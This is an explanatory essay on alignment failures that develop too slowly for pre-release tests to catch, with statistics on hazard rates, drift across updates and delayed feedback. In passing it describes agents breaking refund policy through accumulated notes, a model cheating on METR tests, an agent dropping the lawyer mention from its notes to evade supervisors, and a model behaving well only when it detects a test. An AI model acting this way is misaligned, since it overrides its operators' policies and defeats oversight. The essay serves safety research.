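# Alignment failures that develop more slowly than experiments and evaluations can follow

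## Slow failures and the tests that precede release

Most of the tests that companies run on an AI system before release are short. Some harmful behaviour develops only over weeks of operation, through notes and habits that build up in use, or when large numbers of people rely on one system. Engineers who run the system for an afternoon cannot see it. The problem has become more pressing with AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans a job and carries it out with software tools. People now leave these agents to work alone for days.

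An online shop might spend an hour testing a customer service agent, which can pay refunds, on 200 practice conversations. The agent starts each one with an empty memory, follows the refund policy every time, and passes. After release it runs continuously for six weeks and files a short note after every conversation to look up later. In the first week it pays one refund outside the policy, to a customer who has threatened to sue, and a supervisor lets the payment stand as an exception. The note records only that the refund ended the dispute. When the next angry customer writes in, the agent retrieves that note, pays again, and files a similar note. By the sixth week it pays anyone who mentions a lawyer. Nobody has attacked the agent or altered its model, and the test result was correct for an agent with no notes.

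### Terms

The refunds are an *alignment failure*, a harmful departure of a system's behaviour from what the people who built it or use it intended. The term excludes failures that come only from a lack of skill, such as misreading a smudged receipt. It does cover an agent that reads the receipt correctly, has the policy in front of it and pays anyway. Some cases can be hard to classify, such as an agent that loses track of an instruction after ten hours.

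A *slow failure* is an alignment failure that appears only with more time, accumulated state or scale than the pre-release test included. Whether a failure is slow depends on the test, so one that takes four days to develop is slow if the company tests for an hour but not if it tests for a week.

Testers mostly work in *episodes*, which are bounded runs with a start, an end and a score. Each practice conversation in the shop was an episode. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of an agent's actions over a run. This matters because many safety controls examine single actions rather than trajectories, blocking some actions and asking the user about others. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes the company's own trouble with a long-running model, reports that long runs get around such controls. Each step can look acceptable while the sequence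 leads to an outcome that nobody would approve.

*Evaluation before release* covers whatever a developer, or an outside group it invites, does to examine a system before real users depend on it. *Deployment* begins when people, possibly the developer's own staff, start using the system for real work. In an *A/B test*, a company randomly assigns users of a live product to one of two versions and compares what happens to them. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the version. A/B tests tend to be short, though some companies keep a random group on the old version for months or years (a long-term holdout) to catch late effects.

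### Why a test misses a slow failure

A test may end too soon to catch a failure. While fixing failures that its existing evaluations had missed, OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs. An agent told at nine in the morning not to contact suppliers might comply until noon and write to one in the evening, and a twenty-minute test would miss this. OpenAI's staff had seen the failures during limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. They paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain instructions, and then restored limited access. This is OpenAI's own account and gives no failure rates, so it shows that there was a gap between testing and use at one leading developer, but not how large the gap was.

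A test can run long enough and still miss a failure if it starts without the state that builds up during use. State is whatever carries over from earlier use into the next task: the notes in an agent's memory, the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) if the developer keeps training it on new data, and the habits of the people around it. Habits are the easiest to overlook. For example, a clerk at a clinic might check every letter that an AI system drafts. In the first week she reads them line by line and catches the one in fifty with a wrong dose. By the third month she has seen hundreds of good letters and signs them without reading them. The system's error rate is the same as in the pilot, but now the errors reach patients. Running the system for three months on practice letters would not have revealed this problem, because it came from a change in the clerk's habits.

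Other harms don't appear in any single run. Suppose the buyers at ten thousand small firms all ask the same assistant to recommend a packaging supplier, and it always recommends the same sound, cheap one. A grader who reads the conversations one by one will mark every answer as good. A year later, the other suppliers have closed and the remaining one has doubled its price. The largest version of this worry is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps.

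Agents can also form a population. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed ten agents with persistent memory in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. All the towns had the same roles and the same rules against theft, violence and arson. Four towns each ran on a single company's model, and the fifth ran on a mixture. Agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in the single-model town and in 0.4% in the mixed town. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no violations in the single-model town and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town.

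Three actions are too few to support a claim, and the all-Grok town had lost its whole population within four days, so its rate covers a much shorter period than the mixed town's. The researchers, who work for the company that built the platform, report one representative run per town and offer the results as illustrations of what can happen. Still, nobody could have found the tenfold difference for Grok by testing the model alone. The researchers also observed that the towns had visibly diverged within the first week, which is evidence against the idea that such failures need months to develop. A week of testing would probably have been enough to catch the divergence, though an hour would have missed it.

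### Rare failures and hidden failures

People who find a failure after release often call it slow when it was only rare. If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of episodes, a test of *n* independent episodes catches it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of finding it, and a test of 300,000 has about a 95% chance. Such a fault is quick, since it can occur in the first minute of the first conversation, and a tester with enough money can find it by running more of the same conversations. For a slow failure, *p* is zero in episodes of the length and starting state that the tester uses, so the probability of catching it is zero however many episodes the tester runs.

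A hidden failure, unlike a slow one, needs no time to develop. Suppose a model behaves well only when it picks up signs of a test, such as customers who are all called Jane Doe. Its bad behaviour would begin on the first day of deployment. A longer test would not reveal it as long as the signs remain. The tester has to make the test harder to tell from real use, or look inside the model for evidence that it is distinguishing the two.

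Rare, hidden and slow failures differ in how the failure rate changes with the agent's age. The rate of a rare failure stays flat from the first day. The rate of a hidden one is near zero in testing and jumps at release, while the rate of a slow one climbs as the agent's run lengthens, its memory fills or its users get used to it. The date a failure is first noticed is not enough to tell them apart, because rare failures can also surface late, when the system has had many more conversations. People monitoring a deployed system can plot the rate against age only if they record how old each agent was, and how much it had stored, when it failed. Even then, the rate may climb for other reasons, such as a change in the kind of customer who writes in.

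### How long tests and runs last

OpenAI describes long-running models whose actions unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks". Akkil and colleagues compare most agent evaluations to exams, with one task, a clean environment and a score within minutes or hours. They say the timescale that matters in deployment is weeks to months.

The most widely quoted measure of task length in AI testing is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays human experts to complete software tasks and records how long they take, using estimates where it has no reliable timing. It runs an agent six times on each task, then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human's time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted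 chance of success is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The figures for 2026 are much higher and much less certain. In January, when it released its current set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at a little over five hours and the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. These values are approximate because METR corrected a statistical mistake in March that had affected its measurements. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

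METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard software. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol has three values because it depends almost entirely on how the evaluators score the cheating attempts.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
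|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | METR, January |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | METR, January |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | Cotra, March |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating scored as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | METR, June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | METR, June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating scored as success | over 270 hours | none given | METR, June |

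METR does not regard any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust. Since 8 May 2026 its chart has also carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite of tasks, because the suite has too few long ones. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The top of the curve therefore depends on a few tasks, most of which have only estimated lengths. In March METR (2026) estimated that correcting for such noise might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a cut anywhere from zero to 60%.

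METR has since extended its tests to longer tasks. On 20 November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes those capabilities as harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that would take humans far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks on which models do worse than on coding.

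METR says its time horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long a human expert would need, and that a 16-hour horizon does not mean an agent can be left alone for 16 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour task may keep an agent busy for only a few hours. The six runs are also independent, so nothing accumulates from one to the next. The score reflects ability, because it records whether the agent finished the task. When METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. It stated that its summary did not attempt to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. This is serious outside testing by the field's standards, but it could miss a slow failure.

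METR itself points out that the tasks are also cleaner than real work. In *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those of four to eight hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons mislead about real use. He puts the task length at 80% reliability at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after an adjustment of his own, and nine minutes inside Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give values 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

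When an agent gets stuck on half its tasks, a person has to keep coming back to look at what it has been doing, which gives some protection against slow failures. That protection weakens as the success rate rises, and at OpenAI the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

### Five kinds of evidence

Tests before release don't cover slow failures, so the evidence has to come from other sources, each with its own weakness. A researcher can show by argument that a failure would follow from certain assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold. In a laboratory experiment, researchers can control the cause, for example by filling one agent's memory and leaving another's empty, but to finish in reasonable time they have to compress months into hours or days, which may change the result. A case report proves that something happened at least once but doesn't show how often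 it happens.

A randomised field experiment compares real users over weeks, and random assignment makes the comparison fair. The experiment lasts only as long as someone will fund it, and the comparison can fail when people who use a system affect those who do not. Observation of deployed systems covers more people over longer periods than any other method, but it usually has no comparison group.

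Sorting the evidence by kind, such as anecdote or trial, shows how strong each finding is. Sorting it by type of harm would hide those differences. Ten anecdotes and one trial about the same harm would look like eleven equal findings, even though the trial may be stronger evidence than all the anecdotes combined.

Observation is the hardest case because it may be the only evidence anyone has for many slow failures. The shop's manager, reading the logs in week six, sees refunds climbing. The cause could be the agent's notes or the end of the holiday season, when more customers complain and threaten to sue. Statisticians call this problem confounding, in which the groups being compared also differ in something other than the factor under study, and that difference affects the outcome. The shop did not run a second agent with its memory wiped every night, which would have shown whether the notes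 were the cause.

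## What a clean short test says about a long run

Suppose the shop had tested its refund agent more thoroughly, in 1,000 separate ten-hour runs, and seen no improper refunds. The manager now wants to leave the agent running for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, without clearing its notes. Whether the clean record supports that decision depends on how the risk of failure changes as a run continues past ten hours, which no ten-hour test can show.

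### Zero failures and the rule of three

The *hazard rate* is the chance that a system fails in the next hour, given that it has not failed so far. An ageing car has a rising hazard, while a batch of light bulbs may have a falling one because the defective bulbs burn out in the first days. The sum of the hazard over every hour of a run is the *cumulative hazard*, H, and the chance of finishing the run without a failure is e^(−H). When H is small, the chance of failure is roughly H. At H = 0.3 it is 26%, and at H = 3 it is 95%.

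As with rare failures, if each run fails with probability *p*, then *n* independent runs all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, a clean record counts as surprising if its probability is below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the largest failure rate at which a clean record would not be surprising, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n*, this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The *rule of three* therefore says that after *n* clean trials, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. For the shop's agent, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 ten-hour runs fail.

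Published safety tests are often too small to support even a claim like that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to sets of harmful prompts and finds that zero harmful answers to 520 prompts is still compatible with a rate as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that answers one such prompt in 1,000 harmfully would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers in a test of that size. Nearly 3,000 prompts are needed to bring that chance below 5%, and the largest of the eight sets reviewed has 2,100. A tester who accepts less confidence needs fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), on certifying systems trained by trial and error, estimates that a 5% bound at 90% confidence requires about 45 clean episodes.

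### From ten hours to a thousand

The shop's bound limits the cumulative hazard over a ten-hour run to about 0.003. If the hazard is constant, it is below about 3 in 10,000 per hour. Over 1,000 hours the cumulative hazard could then reach 0.3, which would give the agent a 26% chance of failing.

Suppose instead that the hazard rises in proportion to time, as it might if each note the agent files makes the next bad refund a little more likely. The hazard at hour *t* is *at*, and the cumulative hazard is *at*²/2. The clean record requires the cumulative hazard at hour ten, 50*a*, to be at most 0.003, so *a* can be as high as 0.00006. At that value, the hazard is 0.06% per hour at hour ten and 6% per hour at hour 1,000. The cumulative hazard at 1,000 hours is 30, which gives the agent about a one in ten trillion chance of running that long without a failure.

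Both figures are worst cases, and the true risk could be zero under either assumption. But the same record is compatible with both a modest risk and near-certain failure. If failures start only at hour 50, for example because the notes have outgrown what the agent can usefully search, a clean ten-hour test puts no bound on the risk.

The manager can avoid this problem by restarting the agent with empty notes every ten hours. The 1,000 hours of service then consist of 100 fresh runs, each of a kind she has tested. The 26% bound holds however the hazard varies within a run, as long as nothing else, such as the supervisor's attention, worsens over the 1,000 hours.

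The arithmetic also requires the runs to be independent and typical of real use. A thousand runs through the same 200 practice conversations will never include a kind of customer missing from those 200. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a more refined method that bounds the chance of a failure testers have not yet seen and lets them stop once the bound is low enough. In its simplest form, it too assumes that inputs come independently from one fixed distribution. That assumption fails for an agent in its sixth week that acts on notes no test agent had. Graders also have to notice the failures. If they miss half of all improper refunds, the bound doubles.

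### The hazard rates of AI agents

Most of the evidence on hazard shape comes from METR's time-horizon data, where time means how long a human takes to complete the task and failure means the task is left unfinished. The shop's hazard differs in both respects.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of work, measured by how long the task would take a human. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about 0.32 of its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

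In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted a Weibull curve, in which the cumulative hazard grows as time to the power *k*. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls over time if *k* is lower, and rises if *k* is higher, as in the shop's second case, where *k* is 2. The estimates of *k* for AI models were all below 1 and clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans. If the shop's agent had a *k* of 0.6, its worst-case risk over 1,000 hours would be only 5%.

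Results from a separate set of tasks seemed to point the other way. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten open models 396 tasks, with three attempts per task under each of two set-ups, and collected 23,392 runs. Average success under the standard set-up fell from 76% on tasks that take a human up to five minutes to 52% on those that take two hours or more. For some models, the fall was steeper than a constant failure rate per step would produce. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76% of the short tasks. At a constant failure rate, it would have succeeded on 33% of tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22%.

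That comparison depends on the factor of four. The "long" tasks take humans at least six times as long as the short ones, and the constant-rate prediction for a factor of six is 19%, slightly below what Qwen3 30B achieved. DeepSeek V3 beat the prediction even at a factor of four, with 85% against 74%. Khanal and colleagues also report that the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. They attribute this to errors that persist from step to step. But long tasks could equally be harder from the first minute, in which case their results would be weak evidence about ageing.

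The overall hazard can fall steeply over time even if no single task's hazard changes. Suppose that half of all tasks are safe, and that on the other half an agent loses half of its surviving runs every hour. In the first hour, 25% of all runs fail. In the fourth, only about 6% of the remaining runs fail, because most of them are on safe tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves fitted to METR's data cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however much data is used. The falling *k* in Ord's account may therefore come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

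Zhao's remedy uses repeated runs of the same task. If two runs must both succeed, their cumulative hazard is twice that of one run. A single run reaches the same total on a task twice as long if the hazard is constant, and on a task less than twice as long if the hazard rises. Comparing the success curves for pairs and single runs therefore gives an estimate of *k*.

In METR's individual run records, the method gave no model a confidence interval entirely within the range for a falling hazard. For all five of the strongest models in the older data release, the intervals indicated a rising hazard. The newer release was less clear. Three of the five strong models that Zhao could test the same way showed a rise, but none of ten models did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

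This is the best available evidence that agents' hazards rise, but it is weak. It assumes that repeated runs are independent, that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. Zhao notes that the result could instead mean that difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than the time a human needs. The paper is a single-author preprint, which states that AI assistants did much of the derivation and that the author checked it. Experiments on goal drift measure a failure much closer to the shop's.

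### Longer and accelerated tests

The shop could divide the same 10,000 hours of testing into fewer, longer runs. The table gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that a 1,000-hour run fails, after a test with no failures.

| Test with no failures | Falling hazard (*k* = 0.6) | Constant hazard | Hazard rising in proportion to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs of 10 hours | 5% | 26% | near 100% |
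| 100 runs of 100 hours | 11% | 26% | 95% |
| 10 runs of 1,000 hours | 26% | 26% | 26% |

If the hazard is constant, a thousand clean 10-hour runs bound the chance of failure in a 1,000-hour run as tightly as ten clean 1,000-hour runs do. The bound from the long runs requires no assumption about how the hazard changes over time, but they take longer to finish. Run in parallel, the short runs take ten hours and the long ones take six weeks, by which time the company may have replaced the version it was testing. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 clean runs of 1,000 hours.

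Accelerated testing is meant to provide the same knowledge sooner. To estimate how long an electronic part will last, engineers run it at a high temperature, then use an established law relating temperature to ageing to convert hours of testing into years of use. Testers of AI agents have no such law, but they can speed up whatever they think causes the ageing. If the shop's agent ages with the number of conversations it has filed, simulated customers could give it six weeks' worth of conversations in a day or two.

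The shop could also copy the notes of agents that have already run for 1,000 hours, start 1,000 short runs from those copies, and measure the hazard at that age directly. The shop would need notes from many agents with different histories, since copies of one agent all share that agent's history. Notes invented by a tester might differ from those the agent would have written.

Testers can also make a risky situation more common than it is in real use. If one real customer in 50 mentions a lawyer and every test customer does, an hour of testing might be equivalent to 50 hours of real business. That conversion holds only if the risk depends only on the number of such customers. No method of this kind speeds up changes in how people around the system behave, such as the clinic clerk who took three months to stop reading the letters.

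None of these tests shows how the risk of failure changes over a run unless the testers compare several points in the run. Zhao suggests cutting the same task to several lengths, running each version repeatedly, and planting errors to see whether the agent recovers.

### Small losses at each update

A system can also degrade through its updates, whether the developer retrains the model or the agent revises its own instructions. Each version may then pass its test even if the total change across versions is unacceptable. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that monitoring would not flag a 1% loss of safety compliance in any single generation, but the same loss in every generation would add up to about 40% after 50 generations (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). The 1% is an illustration, though other researchers have measured safety declines in agents that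 learn from their own experience.

Suppose the shop's original agent follows the refund policy in 99% of trials, and each update lowers that rate by 1% of its current value. The next version complies in about 98%. To tell two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ apart, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference, a tester needs about 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² trials of each version. Telling 99% from 98% takes roughly 2,300 trials of each. Later drops between versions are even harder to detect, because each is 1% of a smaller number and the scores vary more at random, though the gap from the original keeps widening.

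| Update | Compliance | Trials per version, compared with the previous version | Trials per version, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 93% | 10,500 | 170 |
| 10 | 90% | 17,300 | 90 |
| 25 | 77% | 45,000 | 30 |
| 50 | 60% | 103,000 | under 20 |

With 200 trials per version, a manager who compares each version with the last can expect about two alarms in 50 updates, compared with about one if the agent were not changing, so she would have no reason to take them seriously. If she instead compares each version with the original, she has a better than 80% chance of seeing the decline by the sixth update.

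Running more trials does not fix the step-by-step comparison if the manager tolerates small losses. If she allows a loss of two percentage points per update, every version passes even when she knows its compliance rate exactly. Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep: a new drug is approved because it is not much worse than the current one, then becomes the standard for the next. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software whose maker keeps proposing changes. Quality regularly decayed under simple approval rules that ran every test at a fixed error level. Rules that limited errors over the whole sequence of tests controlled the decay and still let most improvements through.

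Feng and colleagues include comparing each new version with the first approved one among the simple rules without guarantees, so a fixed baseline still needs a correction for repeated testing. A maker who may submit 50 versions has 50 chances to get a bad one approved by luck. Their simulations also assumed a constant patient population. If a shop's customers change, a score from last year may reflect last year's customers, so the shop should run the original agent again, with its original notes, on the same conversations as the newest one. This requires a working copy of the original, which a shop that rents its model may lose when the supplier retires that version.

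## Learning from deployment when feedback arrives late

If tests before release cannot show how a system will behave in its sixth week, its developer could release it cautiously and learn from what happens. OpenAI calls this *iterative deployment*. The company releases a system in a limited form, monitors it, fixes problems, and then widens access. Whether this catches a slow failure depends largely on how long the evidence takes to arrive.

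### The case for learning from deployment

According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, to arrive in a sudden jump. It could only practise for that jump by treating each weaker system with more caution than its apparent power called for, as it did when it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, in which people learn to make the next one safe by using the current one, so it holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

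OpenAI gives two other reasons. One is that society needs time to adjust to the technology, a point it also makes in *Our approach to AI safety*. The other is that real use exposes failures nobody predicted. After its trouble with the long-running model, OpenAI wrote that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and that testing therefore needs to be combined with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back a release. For riskier systems, it may give access only to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. It concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

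OpenAI does not say how long it should watch a limited release before widening it. In March 2025 Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, argued that the document tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A slow failure could not meet that standard on release day, because the evidence for it would not exist yet. An earlier version of the document, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, described the old caution as "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. OpenAI has since softened that word to "outsized".

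Learning from deployment works for failures that appear quickly. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users noticed that the model had become overly flattering.

### Wentworth's objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the main objection in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth agrees that if this loop works for AI, people will probably fix the problems and survive. He concludes that the fatal cases are mostly those in which the loop breaks, and that safety research should concentrate on them.

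His argument applies to smaller harms as well. Suppose a new system has 90 faults that show within a week and ten that take two years. After a year of repairs, its maker has fixed 85 of the quick faults and none of the slow ones. Only 15 faults remain, but two-thirds of them are slow. Users report fewer problems every month, so the system seems to be getting safer, but the worst faults may still be there.

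Wentworth's example of a slow fault is leaded petrol. It solved a real problem by making engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test of the fuel would have found nothing wrong. A test that could reveal the harm had to run for decades on a large population, and he points out that the public became the test subjects. The example is less clear-cut than he suggests, because doctors knew that lead was poisonous long before companies added it to petrol in the 1920s, and the companies sold the fuel anyway. The delay made the harm easier to ignore but was not its only cause.

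Wentworth also describes how the loop can break for reasons other than delay. Someone might ask an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator, find that it works perfectly, and share the plans without asking whether the design could be turned into a bomb. Repairs may also hide the problem. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard, so they remove the messages and the software fails silently.

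He sees the same effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to earn higher ratings. The training fixes some faults, but it also favours answers whose faults the raters miss. In the refund shop, suppose the manager penalises the agent whenever a supervisor spots a refund note that mentions a lawyer. The agent might stop paying such refunds, or it might keep paying them and leave the lawyer out of its notes. Either change would reduce supervisors' complaints to zero.

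### Counting the corrections

A short calculation shows how much delay costs even when nothing is hidden. A *correction cycle* consists of waiting for evidence of a failure and then repairing it. The number of cycles a company can complete is

corrections = time available ÷ (feedback delay + repair time).

The time available might end when so many people depend on the system that its maker can no longer withdraw it. If that takes three years and each repair takes three months, a company that gets evidence after two weeks can complete ten cycles of three and a half months. A company that gets evidence after 12 months can complete two cycles of 15 months.

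Meanwhile, more people start using the system. If the number of users doubles at a steady pace, the number exposed when the company discovers the failure is the starting number × 2^(delay / doubling time). The table assumes that use doubles every six months, and its last column also assumes that each repair has a 50% chance of working.

| Feedback delay | Corrections in three years | Users at discovery, compared with release | Chance that the failure remains after all corrections |
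|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 10 | 1.06 times | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 6 | 1.4 times | 1.6% |
| 6 months | 4 | 2 times | 6% |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 times | 25% |
| 24 months | 1 | 16 times | 50% |

Repairs also have to reduce the failure rate faster than use grows. Suppose each repair halves the failure rate per user, and the number of users grows 64-fold in three years. Ten repairs in that time would cut the failure rate to about a thousandth and total monthly harm to about a sixteenth of their starting levels. With only two repairs, the rate would fall to a quarter, but monthly harm would rise to 16 times its starting level. When each repair halves the rate, total harm falls only if the time between repairs is shorter than the time in which use doubles.

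The company could instead keep the number of users fixed until the delay has passed, then double it. Growing from 1,000 users to a million takes ten doublings, so the waiting adds up to 20 weeks with a two-week delay and ten years with a 12-month delay. Few companies would wait ten years, and the schedule only makes sense if they know beforehand how long the failure takes to appear.

Delay also makes the lessons outdated. METR estimates that the best models' time horizons double every 89 days. At that rate, a failure discovered after 12 months comes from a model about four doublings behind the newest one, so OpenAI's warning about lessons from earlier models applies fully.

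All these figures depend on assumptions chosen for illustration, and the count assumes that each cycle ends before the next begins. A company can start a second repair before it knows whether the first one worked, but it would be guessing.

### Measures that arrive early

Companies rarely wait 12 months for a result when they can get a cheaper one in two weeks. Wentworth quotes a 2019 essay by another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, on the consequences of relying on quick feedback. Christiano writes that someone can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping those that work. Trial and error is not enough to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no early result shows whether he was helped. Christiano's other examples include the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction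 and helping them live good lives.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarizes the mechanism, though its author doubts that the scenario is likely enough to worry about. Goals that are easy to measure have always been easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure, and machine learning widens this gap far beyond anything in human institutions. Powerful systems then optimize the easy measure well past the point where it still tracks what people wanted.

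Delay makes this worse partly because slower feedback allows fewer adjustments. The shop sees customer ratings within two weeks, and improper refunds raise those ratings. The cost of the refunds appears in the annual accounts. Over three years, the manager can adjust the agent ten times in response to ratings and twice in response to the accounts, so most of her changes will follow the ratings even if she cares more about the accounts.

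Christiano expects that, for a while, people will notice when their quick measures diverge from slow outcomes and will patch the measures. As the systems grow more complex, he expects patching to become too hard for unaided human judgment and to rely on trial and error too. He thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. His argument is about incentives and includes no measurements. It would fail if people regularly checked their quick measures against slow outcomes and acted on the results.

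### What theory proves about delayed feedback

Mathematicians have studied a simplified version of the problem. In *online learning*, a program makes a long series of decisions and learns from the outcomes as it goes. For example, a system that chooses advertisements for a website has to pick them for new visitors before it knows whether an earlier visitor clicked. Researchers measure such a program by its *regret*, the total reward that the best single fixed strategy would have earned minus what the program earned.

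Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved how much delay can increase regret. In a *stochastic* problem, where outcomes come independently from one fixed distribution and past evidence therefore stays valid, delay adds a fixed penalty to the regret. In an *adversarial* problem, where outcomes can follow any sequence, including the worst one for the learner, delay multiplies the regret.

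What counts in both cases is *G*, the largest number of decisions that are awaiting their outcomes at any one time. If R(*n*) is the bound on regret after *n* decisions without delay, then with delay it becomes roughly

- R(*n*) plus a constant times *G*, in the stochastic case;
- (*G* + 1) × R(*n* ÷ (*G* + 1)), in the adversarial case.

The adversarial bound comes from a method that keeps several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm. For each decision, the program uses a copy that is not waiting for an outcome, and it creates a new copy if all of them are waiting. No copy experiences a delay, but each learns from only a fraction of the decisions. With 99 outcomes outstanding, there are 100 copies, and each learns from about 1% of the decisions. Weinberger and Ordentlich had shown in 2002 that no method can guarantee less regret than this one when the delay is fixed and known and the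 program eventually learns what every option would have earned. Joulani and colleagues did not know whether the same holds when the program learns only about the options it chose.

In many problems the regret without delay grows with the square root of *n*. The table shows the bounds for that case, with all constants set to 1. An advertising system might make the million decisions, and a company that changes its product every two weeks for three years would make the 78.

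| Decisions | Outcomes awaited at once | Regret without delay | Stochastic, with delay | Adversarial, with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 10,000 |
| 78 | 1 (two-week delay) | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| 78 | 26 (12-month delay) | 9 | 35 | 46 |

The delay barely affects the advertising system in a stochastic world, because the system has so many decisions over which to recover. The company has far fewer, and if each bad decision loses one unit, it can lose at most 78, so a bound of 35 or 46 guarantees very little. The table's second row shows that the company would learn almost as much with a two-week delay as with no delay.

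A deployed AI system fits neither the stochastic nor the adversarial setting well. Its users change, which rules out a fixed distribution. If an agent keeps notes, its decisions also affect its later ones, so a refund today makes a refund next week more likely. Regret against one fixed strategy does not capture that effect. Later researchers have studied delayed feedback in problems where each decision alters the next situation, and have looked for methods that handle both stochastic and adversarial outcomes. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) cites both lines of work.

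The adversarial bound also requires that the feedback delay not depend on the decision. Slow failures violate this requirement because harms appear later than benefits. A change that raises ratings in the first week and causes losses in the twelfth month will look like a success for almost a year.

### Crediting an outcome to the right decision

Joulani and colleagues assume that every late outcome arrives with a timestamp that identifies the decision behind it. This is true of a click on an advertisement but not of most late harms.

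Suppose the company that changes its product every two weeks starts losing customers, and it believes such losses begin nine to 15 months after their cause. It made 13 changes in that six-month window, and any of them could be responsible, as could a combination of them or a new competitor. If such losses began one to three weeks after their cause, the window would contain only one or two changes.

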